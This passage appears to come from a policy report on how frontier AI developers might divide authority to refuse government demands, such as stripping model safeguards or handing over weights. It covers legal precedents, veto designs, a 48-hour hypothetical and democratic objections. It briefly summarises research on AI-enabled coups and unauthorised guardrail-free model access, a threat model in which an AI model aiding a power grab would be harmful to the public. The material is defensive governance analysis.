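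In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the resulting lawsuit. He held that the merger agreement listed all of the board's powers, and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors could still challenge the eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments. Days later the company named three new independent directors. Cohen said it had appointed them improperly, while a spokeswoman told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that they gave the company the governance the merger agreement required.

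The Ben & Jerry's Foundation plans to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum disputes the foundation's account. Sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026), so customers have evidently not punished the owner for defeating the board.

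Anthropic's trustees hold a stronger position than the Ben & Jerry's directors, who sat inside a subsidiary whose owner could rewrite the bylaws. Because of Castel's ruling, it matters who could enforce the OpenAI safety committee's contract if executives ignored it. California's attorney general could probably try, since the state required the contract. Nobody outside the dispute had a similar power to act for the Ben & Jerry's board.

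### What the known cases leave out

Like the 2026 disputes, these cases leave out any compliance that stayed secret. The public learned of Yahoo's 2008 defeat only after Snowden's leaks, and of the alleged email scanning more than a year after it began. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo secretly scanned emails for US government* noted that nobody knew whether other companies had received similar orders. After leaks in 2005 and 2006 revealed that telephone companies had helped the NSA, customers sued, and Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008. Executives who recall that history may expect quiet compliance to do them little harm even if it becomes public.

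Famous refusals are also an unrepresentative sample. Apple could afford the best lawyers and had many customers who cared about privacy. Levison had no shareholders to answer to. A company with neither advantage may have refused, lost under a gag order and never been able to tell anyone. The well-known cases therefore probably make refusal look more common and safer than it is.

None of these companies held anything like a frontier AI model. The government wanted Yahoo's data because of who had written the messages, but it could use a model for almost any task. Levison could frustrate the FBI by closing his service, but this would not work for an AI developer that had already delivered its model's weights, and closing would leave nobody to maintain the safeguards. However, a developer may have more to bargain with than Levison had, because the government needs it to keep improving the model.

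## Proposed ways to divide the authority, and the case against a strong veto

In past cases, one or two people usually decided. Several researchers have proposed rules that would involve more people, but none is known to have published a full design for answering government demands. Some of the mechanisms described here therefore have no known proposer and are hypothetical, based on corporate law and the theory of vetoes.

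### Existing proposals

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined an extreme version of the problem in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a head of state or the head of an AI company might seize power with very few helpers. The researchers asked developers to write rules against assisting coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts, and to prevent unauthorised access to models without guardrails. This advice addresses capture as well as coercion, because it is meant to guard against both company leaders and officials. It does not specify who should decide whether access is authorised when officials insist that it is.

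A later list, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, relies less on companies, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep data on how officials use a model. It proposes that the government log its own use of AI, that software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee, and that whistleblowers in national security work be free to talk to Congress. It also suggests that researchers at rival developers individually pledge to boycott certain uses, which could give staff a collective veto if enough of them kept the pledge.

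*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working design. It proposes an independent team inside each frontier developer, paid from a common fund and able to halt any action on a short, published list. The list covers large training runs, releases of very capable models, and AI agents operating outside a closed test environment. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to halt an action would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The list does not cover removing safeguards for a government customer, so a developer would have to add that.

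Gadinis, the law professor who wrote about Altman's dismissal, proposed in Fortune that companies name the people who set safety policy, record their reasons, and report compliance to an independent board committee. Courts would then judge whether the process was serious, much as they do when a board sells a company. The *AI Governance Annex* from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, calls on companies to disclose how they respond to government interventions in AI services. The coalition also expects directors to know its principles on free expression and privacy, but does not expect companies to tell them about each demand.

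### How the devices would work

Rosenbacke and colleagues model refusal on a rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. A developer could apply the same rule to a protected list of actions, such as removing safeguards or delivering model weights. The chief executive, the head of safety and a board committee would each have to approve such an action in writing, so any of them could block it.

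As the earlier veto calculation showed, that rule also blocks proper demands more often. One hypothetical remedy is to let a single refusal lapse after 14 days unless a second approver confirms it. Officials would then have to persuade all three approvers to get a demand met within 14 days, but only two if they could wait longer.

A fixed delay gives the other approvers time to act. The company would record each demand when it arrived, and the record would automatically alert the general counsel and the independent directors, so the chief executive could not keep the demand from them. For anything on the protected list, the company could not comply until seven days after the alert unless every approver agreed to waive the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a record before each important decision takes effect, and argue that secrecy should cover its content but never its existence.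 Under US law, however, a national security letter can forbid the recipient to disclose that the letter exists. A developer could ask officials in advance for permission to notify a fixed list of directors.

Red lines are uses that a company rules out before anyone asks. A red line in a contract binds the customer too, but the two parties can quickly amend it. Officials are also less willing to sign one. Lawfare reported that a Pentagon memo directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military work. The agency that manages much civilian procurement has proposed similar terms.

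A red line in the company's charter would be harder to remove, because Delaware normally requires both a board resolution and a shareholder vote to amend a charter. A founder with a majority of the votes could carry the shareholder vote alone, so the charter should also require a trust's consent. Such a provision would suit a red line on surveillance better than one on weapons, because Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that he considered current models unreliable, and a company may want to revise that judgement every year.

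The board committee of cleared directors described earlier could hear secret demands. No one is known to have proposed this idea either. The directors would need their clearances well before any dispute, and at least one clearance should come from an agency other than the Pentagon, such as the Energy Department. All these agencies answer to the president, so using more than one helps more against an official acting alone than against the White House.

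Outside counsel chosen by the board would be another safeguard, though again no one is known to have proposed it. Recipients of a national security letter may consult a lawyer, so outside counsel may sometimes be the only independent person able to see a demand. Counsel could also tell the approvers whether a supposed order was only a request. But nine law firms settled with the Trump administration in 2025, so a board should ask how much of a firm's other business depends on the government's goodwill.

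A trust with members in, say, the United States, Canada and Britain would be harder for one government to intimidate. This arrangement is also hypothetical. But the foreign trustees probably could not read classified demands, US officials might treat their veto over classified work as foreign control, and the British government could put pressure on the British trustee. Such trustees would be more useful for slow decisions that need no secret information, such as whether to amend a red line in the charter.

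The people who can refuse need protection from dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would protect the outsider who holds the power to stop. A developer could extend this protection to its general counsel and head of safety. From when someone records a demand until 30 days after the developer answers it, only the independent directors could dismiss them, and only for misconduct. The chief executive should not have the same protection, because the board may need to remove a leader whom officials have bribed or intimidated. No company rule can stop the government from revoking their security clearances.

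### A secret request with a 48-hour deadline

Suppose a developer has adopted all the measures above, and a defence official calls its chief executive at 6 p.m. on a Wednesday. The official wants the newest model, without its usual cyber and biological safeguards, on a classified network within 48 hours. Developers often train such versions for internal testing, so that could be enough time. The official cites no law and asks the chief executive to keep the request secret.

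| Hours | Who acts | What they do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Chief executive | Records the request, which alerts the general counsel, outside counsel and three cleared directors | The chief executive tells nobody |
| 1–6 | General counsel | Asks for the request in writing and for the law behind it | The official will not write anything down |
| 6–24 | Outside counsel and cleared safety staff | Advise whether the company may refuse, what the model could do, and whether a narrower version would serve | Nobody with a clearance knows the safeguards well |
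| 24–36 | Cleared directors | Question the official and the chief executive separately | The official says the directors have no need to know |
| 36–44 | Chief executive, head of safety and directors' committee | Vote in writing | One threat sways all three |
| 44–48 | General counsel | Gives the company's answer | Officials punish the company or go to a rival |

Because the official has no legal order, the company's default answer is no. Even if all three approvers support the proposal, the seven-day delay rules out delivery by Friday unless they also agree to waive it. They might instead offer to have the company's cleared staff run the model on the official's problem and hand over the results, while the company keeps the weights.

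If the official came back at hour 30 with an order under the Defense Production Act, the approvers would lose their veto. The company's lawyers would ask a court to suspend the order, perhaps arguing that the Act cannot force a company to make a new product. If the court declined, the company would comply under protest. Companies normally have at least ten working days to reply to a priority order, so this one might gain time unless officials invoked the emergency rules.

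The most serious failure comes in the first hour, when the chief executive could hide a demand from the committee and decide it alone. In the earlier arithmetic, a single decider gave in to half of all improper demands and three independent approvers gave in to 12.5%. If the chief executive hid one improper demand in five, the company would give in to 20% of all improper demands, and half of those concessions would come from the hidden ones. To reduce this risk, the engineers who control access to the weights should refuse to release a model without the committee's signed approval. A chief executive acting in secret would then have to deceive or recruit them, as Yahoo's leaders reportedly recruited its email engineers.

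The approvers might also have the power to refuse and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They consider a power to stop only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A developer could rehearse the 48-hour request once a year, with someone playing the official, and disclose publicly that it had done so.

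### The objection that nobody elected the company

Pentagon officials argue that a company should not limit what an elected government may lawfully do in defence. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters in February that Congress writes laws, the president signs them and agencies work out the rules. He said a company that adds its own policies is taking over their job, which he called "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He did want guardrails suited to military work.

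Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, said that letting executives go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with would produce a "corporatocracy", Fortune (2026) reported. He also argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, so a supplier that enforces the ban gains a say in that decision. Rob Wiblin (2026) of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours relays this argument but disagrees with Luckey.

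Dividing the veto does not answer this objection and may make it worse. Voters did not choose the chief executive, or the trustees, safety officers and outside directors who could each now block something the government wants.

President Trump turned the argument into policy in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Trump justifies the policy as preserving an unbroken chain of command and accountability from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. Klare (2026) concluded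 in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that officials seem determined to prevent another dispute like Anthropic's.

The memorandum concerns systems that the military already depends on, so a switch that turns off a deployed model plainly conflicts with it, but a vote on whether to supply a new version conflicts much less. A developer that wants Pentagon work should therefore make its approval decisions before delivery, although officials might still treat repeated refusals as grounds for ending its contracts.

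Some scholars who dislike the Pentagon's methods share part of the objection. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, argues that democratic processes, not companies' product design, should settle how the government uses its power. He finds it easy to side with Anthropic against this administration, so he offers a harder case in which a president in 2029 wants to drop xAI because it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Anyone designing a veto has to accept that company leaders with very different politics will hold it too. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's "moral fortitude".

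### Declining to sell and defying a law

Rozenshtein also makes much of the argument in reply. A company may put conditions on what it sells, and the government may buy from someone else, so neither can force the other into a deal. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that usage restrictions are extremely common in technology contracts, and that the Pentagon quickly found another supplier in OpenAI. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said the solution was to cancel the contract, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On this view, Amodei did not overrule anyone in February, because the Pentagon lost one supplier's consent but kept every power Congress had given it.

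Daniel Castro argued, in a piece summarised in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), that the threat of punishment turned the disagreement into compulsion. Wiblin adds that a democracy has to protect people from being forced to work on projects they oppose. He also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits that would bind a less scrupulous successor. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is weaker evidence, because people can want such restrictions and still want Congress to write them.

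The reply also weakens as the number of suppliers falls. If the four or five best developers all refused the same use, their private decisions would amount to a national policy that no legislature had adopted. Withdrawing a model from an operation already under way is more intrusive than declining to sell it. A developer that has the right to decline a sale must still obey a valid order, which is why Anthropic switched off its models in June.

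A refusal is easier to defend if a public body can review it. *Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018) describes how technology companies restrain surveillance agencies by insisting on proper procedure and going to court. Both methods leave the final decision to a judge. But courts have limits. Two of them disagreed about Anthropic within a month, and a secret request may never reach one.

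Legislation would last longer than any company's refusal. Rozenshtein points out that a contractual limit disappears when the government changes supplier, but a statute still applies, whoever holds office. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* recommends new legal limits on military uses the public finds unacceptable and stronger legal protections around procurement, rather than trusting either side.

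The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a more specific plan, in which Congress would list certain sensitive government uses of AI and ban them by default. To lift the ban, the president would have to submit a detailed proposal and win Congress's approval. A developer asked to support an unapproved use could then cite the law rather than its own ethical objections. Forethought thinks the annual defence and intelligence bills are a realistic route for such rules, because Congress has to pass those bills. Until Congress enacts such rules, company policies will continue to fill a gap that, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), predates this administration.

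### What a wrong refusal or a slow answer could cost

Fortune (2026) reported that after the January raid that captured Maduro, Michael worried that a guardrail or refusal might interrupt the next operation and put American forces at risk. He had already asked Amodei about missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help to stop. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said every draft contract had allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

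An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the response should not depend on a committee meeting in that time. Approvers should decide on kinds of use before deployment and leave individual operations to the military. Anthropic's exception for missile defence worked this way. A Pentagon official objected, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception", and any list of exceptions will indeed omit some emergency that nobody foresaw.

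A developer could instead permit any lawful use against an attack in progress and review it afterwards. This hypothetical rule would be easy to abuse because officials could call almost anything an attack. It would be safer if the permission expired after 72 hours and the cleared directors received notice within a day.

The 48-hour request might also be proper. Suppose foreign hackers are shutting down hospitals, and officials need a model without cyber safeguards to find the flaw the hackers are using. Patients could die during a seven-day delay, and one stubborn approver could block a waiver. Having the company's staff run the model would solve much of the problem, but only if enough of them had clearances and were on call.

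The government can reduce this risk by buying from several developers. Atkins advises companies to do the same so that one provider's guardrails cannot halt their work, and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors. A wrongful refusal then does less harm, but a justified one also achieves less, because officials can take the same request to another supplier.
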